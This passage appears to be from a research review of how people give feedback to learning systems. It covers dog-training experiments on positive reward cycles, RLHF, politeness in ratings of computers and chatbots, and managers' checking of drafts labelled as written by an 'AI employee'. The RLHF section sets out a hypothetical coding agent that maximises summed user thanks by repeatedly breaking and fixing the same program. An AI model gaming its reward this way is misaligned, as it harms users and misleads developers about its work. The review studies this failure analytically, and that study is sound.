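The dog could also step forward and back repeatedly. The first round trip is worth 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Each later trip is worth 0.81 times as much as the one before, because it starts two steps later. The total is 0.55 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.9, so a reward-maximising dog keeps pacing and never arrives. Even at the doorstep, going in is worth only 1, while turning round and continuing to pace is worth about 2.1.

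This is a positive reward cycle, a sequence of actions that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain in reward. An action-signalling dog given the same feedback goes home, because every reward and punishment signals that it should move towards the house.

Either of two small changes would solve the owner's problem by making going home the better plan: raising the punishment for a step back from 0.5 to 0.75, or lowering the reward for the first step from 1 to 0.75 while keeping the reward for entering at 1. A time limit may not help, because even with only four steps left, the dog earns slightly more by going forward, back, forward and then in. A more short-sighted dog, with a discount of 0.8, walks straight home because the later round trips count for so little.

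Reward schemes are harder to fix in larger tasks. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a pigeon that gets food for moving towards a button. Moving away then becomes valuable too, because the pigeon can approach again for more food. The trainer can punish retreats, but has to foresee every wrong move at every stage and make the punishments severe enough.

They also argue that people often keep applying what they learned after the rewards stop. A student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences may keep writing them after graduation, when the mentor no longer reads his work. A pure reward-maximiser would stop once the praise stopped, but a student who took the praise as information about good writing has a reason to continue.

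### Early attempts to train software with human rewards

Computer scientists ran into these difficulties when they let people supply the rewards for learning programs. The programs often unlearned what they had picked up or acquired habits that their trainers did not notice. Ho and colleagues call these results "spectacularly disappointing".

One possible problem was the assumption that a person's rewards resemble the reward signal the algorithms were designed for. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) examined this assumption by having people teach a simulated robot. Thomaz's doctoral thesis (2006) reported that people teaching an agent in a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen wanted to guide what it tried next as well as judge what it had done. They also used positive and negative feedback in different ways, whereas a standard algorithm treats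 the two as opposite ends of one scale. According to the MIT Media Lab's project page for *Sophie's Kitchen*, people gave more positive than negative feedback overall.

This generosity can cause problems for the learner. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) traced what they called "positive circuits" to trainers' bias towards positive reward. If almost every step earns a reward and reaching the goal ends the session, a far-sighted learner has reason to avoid the goal. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone (2013) found that positive rewards could cause problems even in tasks with no end point.

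Programmers can avoid the cycles by making the learner short-sighted, as in the example with a discount of 0.8, but Ho and colleagues point out that the learner then no longer generalises usefully to future actions. They also cite two groups who programmed machines to interpret human feedback as signals and found that people could teach these machines more easily.

### Teaching virtual dogs

The early studies showed that people's rewards were poorly suited to programs that maximise reward. To find out whether people were using rewards as signals, Ho and colleagues designed a task in which feedback meant to inform would differ from feedback meant to reward.

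Participants recruited online watched a dog move around a three-by-three grid of tiles and chose a response on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats. The dog started at the bottom left and was supposed to walk up two tiles and then right two tiles to reach the house, keeping off the four garden tiles at the bottom right. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an early version of the work, explains that the task used a dog because people know dogs better than they know robots, and are unlikely to credit dogs with the sophisticated thinking they would expect of a child.

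| Experiment | Participants analysed | Learner | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 39 | 24 different dogs, each taking one step | 36 people created a positive reward cycle |
| 1b | 80 | The same, with only physical or only verbal feedback | 36 of 40 did so with physical feedback and 35 of 40 with verbal |
| 2a | 37 | One dog, scripted to improve over 8 days | A six-step loop still earned 0.67 on average |
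| 2b | 41 | The same, over 13 days | The loop earned 0.19, not reliably more than zero |
| 3a | 180 | Dogs that learned from the feedback and sometimes moved at random | People taught signalling learners the full task more successfully |
| 3b | 180 | The same, without random moves | As in 3a |
| 3c | 180 | A four-year-old boy who sometimes moved at random | As in 3a |

In the first experiment, participants judged isolated steps, so none of them saw a dog walk in a loop. The researchers later calculated how a reward-maximising dog would have responded to each person's feedback. A loop up the path, down through the garden and back to the start would have earned an average reward of 1.20. Participants should have been able to see why a dog would like this loop, since 35 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise to no feedback at all.

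Not everyone taught as the communication hypothesis predicts. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one away from the house, and the remaining eight did other things. Ho and colleagues suggest that the 16 may have been teaching "stay on the path" before the rest of the task. This could still be communication, but neither of the two models predicted it.

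Experiment 1b tested whether people use biscuits and shocks as incentives and reserve words for communication. Half the participants could only shock, tap, rub or feed the dog, and the other half could only scold or praise it. The two groups' patterns of feedback did not reliably differ.

In the second set of experiments, participants cut their rewards as the dog improved, and in the longer version the six-step loop stopped being clearly profitable. This is the result most favourable to reinforcement, because a teacher managing incentives would remove the loop. But a teacher giving information would also give less feedback to a dog that already knew the way. After seven perfect days, participants were still giving rewards of about 0.43 for correct steps on the path.

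### Teachers who did not adapt

The third set of experiments was a harder test of the hypotheses because participants trained programs that actually learned from their feedback. In each of the three experiments, the researchers assigned 30 people to each of six learning algorithms. Four of the algorithms maximised reward, and two interpreted feedback as signals. Participants trained the learner for ten game days of up to ten steps each and expected a bonus based on how well it later performed alone.

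All six kinds of learner ended up staying mostly on the path. The signalling learners also went into the house, while many of the reward-maximisers paced about outside collecting praise. A teacher who noticed the pacing could have stopped rewarding steps along the path, but participants did this no more for reward-maximisers than for signalling learners. In experiment 3a, they gave slightly larger rewards to the algorithms that could plan ahead, which were best able to exploit those rewards. Across the experiments, people generally had less success training algorithms that were better at maximising reward.

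The task was possible. The researchers also ran simulated teachers who rewarded the dog only for entering the house from the path and punished it for going backwards or into the garden, and these teachers eventually succeeded with all six algorithms.

The results show convincingly that people's feedback suits a learner that looks for signs, but they are weaker evidence that people *believe* they are teaching such a learner. A participant could have meant the treats as incentives, designed the incentives badly and never worked out why the dog kept turning round. Ho and colleagues mention that positive reward cycles are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning. Those people know that their program maximises reward, so their mistake cannot come from a belief that it looks for signs.

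In the Sophie's Kitchen project, people changed how they gave rewards as they came to understand the agent better. The researchers recommended that an agent show what it is about to do, for example by looking at an object before using it. Participants in the dog experiments saw only the moves, so they may not have understood the learner well enough to change their approach.

*Punishment*, a set of four experiments on how people influence each other, provides more direct evidence about what people expect. Participants thought a punishment that sent a message but imposed no loss on the offender would work as well as one that imposed a loss, and in some situations they preferred it. Ho and colleagues cite related work in which people who punished a wrongdoer felt satisfied only if the wrongdoer showed they had understood the message. The companion users who scolded a chatbot until it apologised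 may also have wanted a sign that it had understood.

### People who know they are training an AI

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis studied people who believed that their choices in the ultimatum game would train an AI. In this game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

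Participants accepted or rejected 24 offers of between $1 and $6, half from an AI and half from another person, and received 5% of the outcome of one randomly chosen round. Rejecting an unfair offer, which the researchers defined as $3 or less, therefore cost at most 15 cents. Some participants learned that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session, when their bonus would rise to 15% of the outcome. A picture of a webcam reminded them of this in every round.

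In the first experiment, after exclusions, the 110 participants who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers than the 103 who did not. The reported test implies a modest difference of roughly 0.36 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ in how they treated fair offers.

These participants could have rejected unfair offers to get better ones for themselves later. The second experiment, which recruited 339 people, therefore added a group who knew that only other people would meet the AI they trained. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to meet the AI themselves. Both groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

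In five later experiments, reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found that the change can last. They invited participants back to play again and told them that this time their answers would not train anything. Those who had trained an AI earlier still behaved as they had while training it.

People who know an AI is learning from them may not be teaching it deliberately. In WashU's announcement, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool said that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" and may simply have followed a natural tendency to reject offers that seemed unfair.

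Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested this by changing what the AI would learn, so that it would respond to offers that the participants or others made in a later session. A calculating participant who expected to make those offers would accept unfair offers during training, both to collect the money and to teach the AI to accept unfair offers from them later. Participants still rejected unfair offers. The researchers interpret this as intuition rather than calculation, although someone who cared a great deal about fairness might also have rejected the offers after careful thought.

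Together, these studies show that knowing about training changes the feedback people give. They do not show that people plan what to teach, so a developer who assumes that every user is teaching deliberately may misread the data.

The 2023 experiments also bear on framing, because each participant received offers from both an AI and a human. People were not reliably more likely to accept offers from one than from the other. Earlier studies had often found a difference, perhaps because participants in some of them met the human proposer, while participants here saw only an anonymous outline. In this experiment, at least, knowing that an AI would learn from the answer mattered more than who had made the offer. However, an AI that makes offers is not necessarily an interlocutor, and nobody asked participants whether they saw it as one.

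### What the dog experiments imply for framing

In the dog experiments, people used rewards as signs with a learner that could not hold a conversation, whether the reward was a word or a biscuit. They did much the same with a child, although the researchers ran that experiment separately and did not compare the two directly. The dog experiments therefore give little support to a clear division between users with interlocutor framing, who would praise an assistant to inform it, and users with tool framing, who would press "thumbs-up" as if adjusting a machine.

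The communicative habit therefore may not require a conversational partner. It seems to suit a learner that can connect one action with a larger plan, and believing that a learner can do this is close to believing that an assistant understands reasons. Many owners would say that their dog has some of this ability. Dogs are also very different from tools, and people talk to them constantly. The experiments don't show whether people would keep the habit if the learner were a thermostat or a program that the researchers described as a device.

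Tool framing may change whom users mean to inform with their feedback, rather than turn that feedback into an incentive. Someone who sees an assistant as a machine can press "thumbs-down" to inform its maker, while someone who sees it as a learner may intend the same click for the assistant.

An experiment could test framing by using the same reward-maximising program throughout and changing only how it is described. If interlocutor framing encourages communicative feedback, people told that the program is a pupil or colleague should create more positive reward cycles than people told it is a tool, and should be slower to remove them. Ho and colleagues varied the learning algorithm and, between experiments, the animal or child on the screen, but they did not vary whether the program was described as a tool or an interlocutor.

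### Where RLHF resembles the dog task

In RLHF, the reward model uses people's choices as evidence, as the signalling learner does, but it predicts a score instead of working out a target policy. The language model is trained on those scores and resembles the reward-maximising dog.

In the simplest version, each response that an annotator compares counts as a single action that ends the episode, so the model can't return to an earlier position to collect praise again. Ho and colleagues note that reinforcement and communication make the same predictions when the learner only has to choose one of several actions. One-step comparisons therefore can't show whether the annotator intended the feedback as reinforcement or as communication.

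Comparisons also remove the effect of annotators' general generosity, which concerned Knox and Stone. An annotator who likes both responses records only which one was better, so a generous annotator and a harsh one can produce identical data. Scores for single responses can still vary with the annotator's generosity.

The problem could return when training covers many steps and adds up the approval. If a developer gives a coding agent +1 each time a user thanks it for fixing a bug and subtracts 0.5 each time it introduces one, the numbers are the same as on the path to the house, and an agent that maximised the total would have reason to keep breaking and repairing the same program. The developer could avoid this by rewarding only the finished program, as the simulated teachers rewarded the dog only for going in, but the agent would then learn nothing from the user's thanks along the way.

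## Politeness and leniency in ratings

The score a person gives a response depends partly on how generous they feel. Someone who thinks an assistant can be treated unfairly has a reason to be generous, especially if the assistant itself asks how it did. Reeves and Nass (1996) describe the same habit between people. If Reeves or Nass phoned a reader to ask about their book, the reader would probably be polite and call it fine, but might be less positive if somebody else phoned.

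### A computer that asks about itself

Nass, Moon and Carney tested whether people extend this courtesy to machines. Their 1999 paper on politeness to computers reports two studies of 30 people each, one with a computer that used text and one with a computer that spoke. The computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, then gave a 12-question test. It told all participants that they had answered the same eight questions correctly. As it went through the answers, it also praised its own teaching, so that participants knew what a polite evaluation of it would be.

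Participants then scored how well a list of adjectives, such as "competent" and "friendly", described the sessions. In each study, ten people answered on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer elsewhere and ten on paper. The computer that asked about itself got more positive ratings than the other computer or the paper form collected. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, gives the original averages as 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".)

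The ratings on the same computer were also more uniform. The standard deviation of participants' scores, averaged across adjectives, was 2.0 on the same computer and 2.5 on the other. The researchers took this as a second sign of politeness, because earlier work had linked more varied answers to greater honesty.

The computer had few humanlike features. It called itself "this computer", never "I", and expressed no emotions. The participants were experienced computer users. But with only ten people in each condition, the studies could detect only a very large effect, and small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate its size. These studies also varied who asked the questions, but not what participants thought the computer was, so they tested a rating habit that users may have whether they see a computer as a tool or an interlocutor.

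### Why the average and the spread both matter

Suppose a user's honest scores for a poor, a mediocre and a good lease summary would be 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If politeness adds a point to each, the scores become 3, 6 and 9. A developer would overrate the assistant but could still see which summary was best and by how much. The inflated average would mainly distort comparisons, such as one between an assistant that asks users to rate it and one whose maker sends a separate survey.

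If the user is instead unwilling to go below 6, the scores become 6, 6 and 8. The poor and middling summaries now have the same score, and no later adjustment can recover the difference because the user never recorded it. Training a model on such scores would not favour the middling summary over the poor one.

The narrower spread in the 1999 paper is only indirect evidence of this second problem. Everyone had the same lesson, so nobody rated both a good lesson and a bad one. Their answers could also have been similar because they sincerely agreed.

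### Handhelds, phones, robots and desktops

Later experiments have mostly failed to find an effect as large as the original. Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002) found in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* that people were not polite to handheld computers. The "media equation" is Reeves and Nass's wider version of the idea that computers are social actors.

*Media Equation Revisited* (Hoffmann, Krämer and colleagues, 2009) found partial evidence of politeness toward Max, an animated character who talked with 63 people for ten minutes. Participants rated Max better when he asked the questions himself than when they filled in a paper form in front of him, but only on competence, one of four scales. Ratings on paper in another room, where politeness should have mattered least, did not differ reliably from those given to Max.

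In 2018, researchers at the University of Würzburg ran a version of the original experiment with a smartphone instead of a desktop computer. The phone taught 108 people facts about Canada and displayed messages praising its own teaching. Participants then rated its teaching on the same phone, on another phone supplied by the researchers or on their own phone. Ratings did not reliably differ between the first two groups, which correspond to the main comparison in the original. Participants who answered on the tutor phone did give it better ratings than those who answered on their own phones, whose ratings were also more varied.

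The low scores came mainly from people who felt close to their own phone. They rated the tutor phone 5.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.4 from people who felt less close to theirs and 7.9 from people who answered on the tutor phone. The researchers suggest that participants may have favoured their own phone as a member of their group. That would still be a social reaction to a machine, though a different one from sparing the tutor's feelings.

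In a study at the Bundeswehr University Munich, participants rated a robot no more favourably when it asked for the rating itself. The 107 students chatted with the humanoid robot about colours for roughly 90 seconds, then rated it aloud to the robot itself, a second robot or a tablet. Its likability averaged 3.05 out of 5 when it asked and 3.09 when the tablet did. Ratings of the conversation's quality averaged above 4 in all three groups, so participants may have had no criticism to hold back on that measure.

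Heyselaar's study is the closest replication of the original. In 2022, 132 people in the Netherlands took the same lesson and test from a desktop computer, following the original scripts. The average rating was 5.7 whether people gave it on the same computer or a different one, and the spreads were similar (2.2 and 2.1, respectively). With this many participants, the result is hard to reconcile with an advantage of more than about 0.3 standard deviations for the computer that asked about itself. The original study found a difference of more than one standard deviation.

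Heyselaar concludes that the effect occurs with new technology and fades as people get used to it, but also suggests that participants may have been polite on both machines because people now assume that computers are connected and the first one might see their answers. The averages fit this explanation, since both groups in 2022 were about as positive as the polite group in the original study. They would fit equally well if Dutch students liked the lesson more. A paper form might have helped to tell these explanations apart, but Heyselaar left that condition out because a change of medium can alter ratings by itself.

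Age may account for some of the disagreement. According to *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, adults aged 18 to 29 no longer respond to computers socially, while older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, still do. The study attributes this to young people's familiarity with computers. Heyselaar's participants were 23 years old on average.

### Smart speakers and language models

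If politeness wears off with familiarity, people should still be polite to newer devices. Schneider (2022), in *Voice Assistants are Social Actors*, tested an Amazon Echo smart speaker on 100 students, half of whom had never used a voice assistant. The speaker asked each student 25 questions about university life. It then thanked them, apologised that it might have misunderstood some of their answers, or blamed them for answers that made no sense, with the ending chosen at random. After that, the speaker asked the students to rate it aloud from 1 to 7, and they then rated it again in a questionnaire on a separate PC.

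| How the speaker ended | Friendliness, told to the speaker | Friendliness, on the PC | Competence, told to the speaker | Competence, on the PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanked the student | 5.35 | 4.96 | 5.32 | 4.99 |
| Apologised | 4.86 | 4.54 | 4.88 | 5.16 |
| Blamed the student | 4.51 | 3.94 | 4.72 | 4.69 |

Students rated the speaker about 0.4 points friendlier on average when they gave their ratings directly to it, and their overall ratings were also higher. Competence ratings did not reliably change. Scores given aloud also varied less between students in every group, as the politeness account predicts, although Schneider did not test this difference.

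Every student rated the speaker aloud first and then on the PC, so the drop in ratings could also have come from the order, the switch from speaking to clicking, or second thoughts during the questionnaire in between. Schneider also excluded 31 people whose sessions had real technical errors, so the results only cover sessions in which the device worked, including those in which it reported an error.

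The students who received an apology rated the speaker's competence lower when they gave the rating to the speaker itself than when they gave it on the PC. Schneider suggests that they were politely agreeing with its self-criticism. The pattern was not statistically reliable, but it fits the reasoning behind the 1999 experiment, in which researchers had the computer praise itself so that praise would be the polite reply. When an assistant apologises for a mistake, the polite response may be to agree that it made one.

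For chatbots based on language models, the evidence is less direct. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* acknowledges Heyselaar's result but predicts that people will still treat these chatbots socially, because they are new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. A test modeled on the 1999 study would have a chatbot ask half its users to rate it within the conversation and a separate page ask the other half the same question.

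*InterviewPlayground* (2026) compares real and simulated participants in interviews conducted by an AI. Real people who disliked a question often did not tell the interviewer, but reported it in a survey afterwards. Simulated participants were more direct and said things like "I don't really want to get into it." The real participants may have kept quiet out of politeness, or because the survey gave them an obvious place to complain. In either case, a developer who tests an assistant on simulated users may expect real users to complain more openly in conversation than they will.

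The rating buttons under a chatbot's reply do not clearly match either condition of the original experiment. They appear in the same window as the assistant, but the user may think the company is asking for the rating. Tool framing could make users more likely to think this, and then even a polite user would have no reason to rate leniently to spare someone's feelings.

### One chatbot with three descriptions

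The experiments described so far varied who asked for the rating. In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu, Ed Finn and Pattie Maes instead varied what people believed about the chatbot. They asked 310 people to talk with a mental health companion for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend, according to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*

Each participant first read one of three descriptions, chosen at random. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*, one group read that the chatbot was an ordinary text-completion program without motives, another that its makers had trained it to have empathy, and the third that it was manipulative and would act nice only to sell a service. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model, and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a rule-based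 program from the 1960s.

Most people accepted the favourable and neutral descriptions. Of those told that the chatbot cared, 88% believed it, and 79% of the neutral group believed the chatbot had no motives. Only 44% of those warned about manipulation thought it was manipulative. Liu suggested that the warning had prompted people to form their own opinion.

The description also affected the ratings. People who expected a caring chatbot rated it as more effective, including at giving mental health advice, than people who believed it was manipulative. Part of this difference depends on participants' beliefs, which the researchers could not assign, and some people may have decided the chatbot was manipulative because their conversation had gone badly.

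The sentiment of the conversations also grew more positive over time when users believed the chatbot cared, and more negative when they believed it was manipulative. The study describes a feedback loop in which a warm message gets a warm reply, which encourages another warm message. According to Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*, one possible mechanism is that courteous prompts steer a model towards patterns it learned from courteous writing.

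This loop makes the ratings harder to interpret. Participants using GPT-3 all had the same program but did not all read the same replies. Someone who expected the program to be caring may have given a high score out of leniency, or may have had a better conversation and rated it accurately. The ELIZA results help a little, because its simple rules gave it less scope to adapt. MIT News reports that the effects were stronger with GPT-3, and Scientific American reports that the expectation effect did not appear with ELIZA. This suggests that the replies contributed to the effect. Researchers could isolate leniency by giving people different descriptions of the program and then asking them all to rate the same finished transcript.

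The three descriptions map only roughly onto tool and interlocutor framing. The text-completion program without motives is close to a tool, while the caring companion and the manipulative salesperson are both interlocutors. People who believed the salesperson description gave lower ratings. Interlocutor framing therefore cannot have a single effect on ratings, because users who attribute motives to an assistant may see those motives as good or bad.

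### When people think a human wrote it

Other experiments keep the text or the exchange the same and change its supposed author. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants rated advice from ChatGPT alongside advice they had written themselves. When they knew its source, they rated ChatGPT's advice about as effective as their own (both 5.6, averaged over the two orders of presentation) but much less authentic (5.3 against 6.3). When they were told that another participant had written it, they rated it more positively than their own.

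Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, report a similar result for relationships between strangers. AI-generated messages created more closeness than messages from people, but only when they were labeled as human. The label also affects how much people reveal about themselves. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which only the introduction to the chat differed.

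These studies vary who readers think wrote the text, so they do not test whether an assistant gets better ratings when it seems more human. A reader who thinks a person wrote some advice also believes that somebody spent time on it and perhaps has been through something similar. A user with interlocutor framing knows that the assistant is software and may believe none of this. Annotators also usually know that they are scoring a model's output, so any penalty for AI authorship would apply to all the responses they see.

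### Whether a capable partner gets harsher ratings

Users could also be stricter with an assistant they think highly of. Someone who expects a competent colleague may be more disappointed by a missing lease fee than someone who expects a fallible program. The participant who switched to "boss mode" after a bad failure described this kind of reaction.

An experiment at the University at Buffalo suggests the opposite for minor errors. *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025) reports that more than 300 working adults were given scenarios in which they relied on an AI for a decision at work. The scenarios described the AI either as highly competent or in neutral terms, and the AI then made no errors, minor errors or major errors. People were more forgiving of minor errors when they had read that the AI was competent. After a major error, their trust fell sharply,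 and the favourable description did not help.

If the counter-prediction were right, the competent AI would lose more goodwill than the neutral one, but the reported results do not show this even for major errors. However, participants only imagined the errors and reported their trust, and a user who has just lost an afternoon's work to an error might rate the AI differently. The experiment also tests high expectations more than interlocutor framing, since people can expect a great deal from a calculator without seeing it as a colleague.

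Schneider's smart speaker study provides better evidence of harsh ratings, though the students were punishing the speaker for rudeness. Those it had blamed rated its performance 1.2 points lower on a seven-point scale than those it had thanked, although it had asked both groups the same questions in the same way. People normally resent rudeness only in someone who could have behaved better. A user who treats an assistant socially may therefore overlook a clumsy answer and mark down a correct one for its tone.

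### Who leaves a rating

Every participant in these experiments was asked for a rating, whereas users of a chat assistant can ignore the rating buttons. The results describe how people score an assistant once they have agreed to, but provide little information about who would volunteer a rating.

Users who feel strongly do not always leave a rating. All 20 AI companion users interviewed for *User-Driven Value Alignment* had complained in public, but only nine described giving low scores.

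Politeness may also influence who responds. A user who is reluctant to give an assistant a bad score can give a higher one, as participants in the original experiment seem to have done, or close the window without rating. Both choices raise the average, but when a user doesn't rate, the developer has no score to adjust.

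## Checking an AI's work when it is called an employee

A user who gives a lenient rating may have noticed the assistant's mistakes and decided not to mention them, while one who barely checked the answer never found them. Interlocutor framing could weaken checking if people who see an assistant as a colleague treat it as responsible for its own work.

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 managers the same documents, with planted errors, and attributed the documents to an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. Emma Wiles works at Boston University and her three co-authors at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). On average, calling the AI an employee made no reliable difference to how well managers found the errors, how often they paid to have someone else look, or how much responsibility they accepted.

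Most attention has gone to the subgroup of managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisation charts. These managers checked drafts less accurately when the drafts were attributed to an "AI employee" than when they were attributed to an "AI tool".

### What the managers read

The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leadership presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said AI agents appeared on an organisation or workflow chart. Such an agent might have a name, a job description and monthly performance reviews. Employers, like individual users, can hold both framings at once. Managers with AI agents on the chart were more likely than others to say their organisation framed AI as a teammate (51% against 24%) and more likely to say it framed AI as a tool (76% against 56%).

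About a week later, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment, and the researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. They had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as they could and flag anything that looked wrong.

The tool group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool they had recently started using. The AI-employee group read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, "your AI employee", which had joined their team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's chart. The human-employee group read that the drafts came from Alex, a person with the same six months on the team and the same place on the chart.

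These introductions differ in more than the label. Managers in the tool group had produced the drafts themselves with unfamiliar software, while managers in the AI-employee group were supervising an assistant they had known for six months. Familiarity alone could make someone check less. The human-employee group helps to rule this out, because those managers had known Alex for just as long, so familiarity should have made them check less too.

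### Scoring a review

A manager could catch every error by flagging every line, so a fair score has to count false alarms as well. *Precision* is the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors. *Recall* is the share of the real errors that the manager flags. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, eight of them correctly. Her precision is 8/12, or 0.67, her recall is 8/20, or 0.40, and her F1 is 0.50. If she flagged 100 passages and caught all 20 errors, her recall would be 1.00, but her precision would be 0.20 and her F1 would be 0.33.

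Managers in the tool group had an average F1 of 0.48. About 70% of their flags were correct, but they caught only 41% of the errors. The other two groups did about as well, so reviewers missed most of the errors whatever the label. These scores cover 713 managers, because the other 100 did not submit their reviewed documents.

The researchers then asked managers whether they wanted someone else to review the documents again. Almost everyone did when asking carried no penalty, including 97% of the tool group, so a second version of the question added stakes. A manager who asked for another reviewer gained three reward tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if she had caught more than half. If she declined, she kept the tickets she had. Asking therefore made sense for anyone who thought she had probably missed most of the errors. On these terms, 46% of the tool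 group asked.

Managers also divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, their organisation's leadership and "other".

### The average and the subgroup

The table shows how far the managers who read each employee label differed from comparable managers who read the tool label. All figures are in points out of 100, with F1 and recall multiplied by 100.

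| Outcome | AI employee, all managers | AI employee, no agents on chart | AI employee, agents on chart | Human employee, agents on chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | −0.4 | +1.5 | −6.9 | +5.2 |
| Errors caught (recall) | −0.4 | +1.5 | −7.1 | +5.3 |
| Requests for costly review | +2.6 | −3.1 | +22.1 | −13.7 |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | −1.7 | +0.5 | −9.3 | +6.2 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | +3.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 | No AI involved |

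The average estimate for error-finding is fairly precise, and its standard error implies that calling the AI an employee lowered the average F1 score by at most about four points, if at all. The estimate for review requests is less precise and is consistent with an increase of about ten points.

Some managers may not have noticed the label. When asked later who had drafted the documents, 76% of the tool group and 89% of the AI-employee group answered correctly. Such inattention would shrink any average effect.

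The researchers also asked whether managers would coach or give feedback to the person or AI that had written the drafts, which is similar to correction. About 84% of the tool group were willing. The AI-employee label raised this by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance, while the human-employee label raised it by eight.

The results were quite different among managers with AI agents on the chart. Those who read the tool label had an average F1 of 0.44, and the AI-employee label lowered it by about 0.07, or 16%. The AI-employee label also raised requests for costly review by 22 points, from 50%. Managers who read it assigned nine points less responsibility to themselves, from 51, and eight points more to the AI, from 19.

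### How far to trust the subgroup result

Wiles and colleagues do not report how many managers were in the subgroup. If the subgroup made up 23% of the experiment's participants, as it did of the survey's, it had about 190 managers, or just over 60 for each label.

The estimates are rough because the groups are so small. The researchers' graphs show 90% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals and so exclude zero more easily. Calculated from the standard errors, the 90% interval for the fall in F1 runs from about one point to 12, and the 95% interval almost reaches zero. The evidence for an increase in review requests is stronger, with a 90% interval of roughly 10 to 34 points. For responsibility, the difference between managers with and without AI agents on the chart is significant only at the 10% level.

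The public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), predates the experiment. It lists error detection, requests for review, confidence, governance preferences and attitudes to AI as the main outcomes, with a planned sample of about 790. It mentions neither organisation charts nor the division of responsibility, though the full analysis plan, which is not public, may. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Heil, 2026), a blog post about a later draft of the study, notes that the split by organisation chart was not the primary one the researchers registered. This matters because a sample can be split in many ways, and one of them will often show a difference by chance.

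Some features of the study make a chance finding less likely. The researchers asked about organisation charts before anyone saw a label, and they had a theoretical reason to split the sample by the answers, since "AI employee" may mean little to a manager who has never encountered one. They also split the sample by daily AI use, industry and company size, and the pattern did not appear in any of these splits. Still, organisations choose whether to put AI on their charts. Those that do are larger on average, and the managers surveyed there were more junior, so something else about these workplaces could explain why the label mattered.

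The human-employee group should show whether the subgroup was reacting to AI employees in particular or to employees in general, but the comparison Wiles and colleagues report for this purpose adds little. Their statistical model assumes that the human-employee label has the same effect in every organisation, so switching the baseline from the tool to the human gives the same key result, an 8.4-point difference in the F1 effect between the two kinds of organisation.

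The separate estimates in the last column of the table are more useful. They suggest that managers with AI agents on the chart checked Alex's drafts at least as well as they checked a tool's and asked for less outside review, which supports the researchers' reading. But they are about as imprecise as the other subgroup estimates.

Published accounts give slightly different figures for the fall. The March 2026 manuscript, which the researchers marked as preliminary, gives 16%. The same figure appears in the abstract of an April talk (MIT IDE's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles*, 2026) and in an article about a July version (HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*). Heil gives 17%. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, which summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article by members of the team, gives 18%.

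None of these accounts explains the discrepancy, but a change of measure may account for part of it. The 16% figure is a fall in F1, while BCG says managers identified "18% fewer errors", which sounds like recall. In the March manuscript, recall in the subgroup fell by 7.1 points from 0.37, or about 19%. Later revisions to the analysis could explain the rest. The two-point difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

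BCG's summary has a bigger problem, because it presents the 18% as a result for managers in general. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) does the same with the finding that managers caught fewer errors. The State of Brand correctly limits the 18% to managers with AI agents on the chart.

### Whose mistake it is

Wiles and colleagues explain the subgroup result by whom people hold responsible for errors. Someone who finds a wrong total in her spreadsheet regards it as her own mistake, and she expects to check the figures before she signs. If the total is in an employee's report, she is more likely to regard it as the employee's mistake. Wiles told HRD that if you started calling your spreadsheet Steve, "at some point you might be convinced that Steve made a mistake". People judge more carefully when they expect to answer for the judgment,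 so a label that shifts responsibility to the AI should make them check its work less carefully.

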